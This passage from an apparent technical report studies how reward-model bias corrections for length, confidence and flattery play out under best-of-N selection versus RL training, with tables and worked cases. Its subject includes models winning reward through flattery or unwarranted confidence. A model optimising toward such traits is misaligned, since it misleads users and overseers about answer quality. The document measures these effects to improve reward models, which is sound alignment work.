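| Correct answers, N = 64 (%) | 64.0 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
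| Answers that express no doubt, N = 64 (%) | 61 | 62 | 58 | 66 |
| Answers that flatter the user, N = 64 (%) | 20 | 20 | 22 | 23 |

For model A, accuracy at N = 64 rose by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.2. The share of answers that express no doubt rose by 1 point (−1 to 3), and the share of flattering answers did not change (−2 to 2). Both intervals are within the 4-point limit, so the debiasing method succeeded on the traits measured. The length bias is also nearly gone, since the selected answers are on average 9 words longer than the pool average, and model A's correct answers are 10 words longer.

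For model B, accuracy at N = 64 fell by 2.8 points (0.7 to 4.9), and the share of answers that expressed no doubt rose by 8 points (6 to 10). This counts as harmful substitution because both changes happened, whether or not the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The correction also reversed the length bias. Model B's correct answers are 15 words longer than the pool average, but the selected answers are now 28 words shorter than that average.

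A test at N = 4 would not have shown the loss, because accuracy there changed by only −0.3 points (−2.1 to 1.5). The benchmark would not have shown it either, because it gives one result for the reward model regardless of which language model writes the answers.

The developer then tries the correction at half strength on model B, using new prompts. Accuracy is 1.6 points higher than with the original scores (−0.5 to 3.7), and the share of answers expressing no doubt is 3 points higher (1 to 5). This suggests that the full correction was too strong, but it doesn't establish that the weaker one works, because the interval for accuracy includes zero and the interval for answers expressing no doubt extends past the 4-point limit.

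The full correction works with model A at N = 64 for the traits measured, but it should not be used with model B. The half-strength version needs a larger test. The method does not remove length bias in general, even though the benchmark results seemed to show that it did.

### Why passing best-of-N does not clear a correction for training

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a fixed divergence penalty also depends on their size. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty coefficient β, because exp((r/2)/β) = exp(r/(2β)). This keeps the policy closer to the reference policy but does not change best-of-N selection or ranking accuracy.

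A length correction usually changes the spread of the scores as well as their order, so the same correction can affect selection and training differently. The table uses the earlier formula to show the expected shift in a trait under best-of-64 selection for the four cases from the impossibility theorem.

| ρ | σ₁₃ | Confidence, original → corrected | True reward, original → corrected | Outcome in selection | Outcome in training |
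|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.66 → 1.66 | 0.83 → 1.66 | Success | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.03 → 1.66 | 0.68 → 1.66 | Contaminated success | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.66 → 1.66 | 1.38 → 1.66 | Success | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.17 → 1.66 | 1.76 → 1.66 | Harmful substitution | Overcorrection |

With ρ = 0.5 and σ₁₃ = 0.25, the correction passes a best-of-N test but lowers true reward in training. It reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 2.12 to 1.41, so training with β fixed optimizes less strongly. The smaller spread doesn't weaken best-of-64 selection, which still takes the top-scoring answer, and the corrected scores rank the answers better.

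The opposite can happen too. With ρ = −0.7 and σ₁₃ = −0.1, the correction raises true reward in training from 0.90 to 1.00 but lowers it in best-of-64 selection from 1.78 to 1.66. Here, removing the length term increases the spread of the scores because length had been partly offsetting the other two traits.

The calculation also extends the impossibility result to best-of-N selection. The audit data are the same in all four rows, but selection improves in three and worsens in one.

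Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread. They calculate this spread over the whole audit distribution, which includes differences between prompts. Since those differences don't affect training, the spread among answers to the same prompt would be more informative.

Some training methods, such as GRPO, rescale the scores, so halving every score would not change how strongly they favour better answers. A correction can still change how much of the remaining spread comes from quality and how much from other traits. The safest check is therefore a short training run with the developer's intended algorithm, repeated with several random seeds for both the original and the corrected scores. Comparing the policies at equal divergence from the reference policy, as well as at equal β,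 would distinguish the effect of a better reward from that of weaker or stronger optimisation.

Training can also produce answers that a selection test never includes. Best-of-64 selection chooses among answers that the reference policy already produces fairly often, whereas a long training run can make very rare answers common. A reward model may score those answers inaccurately even if the correction worked well on every candidate pool in the test.
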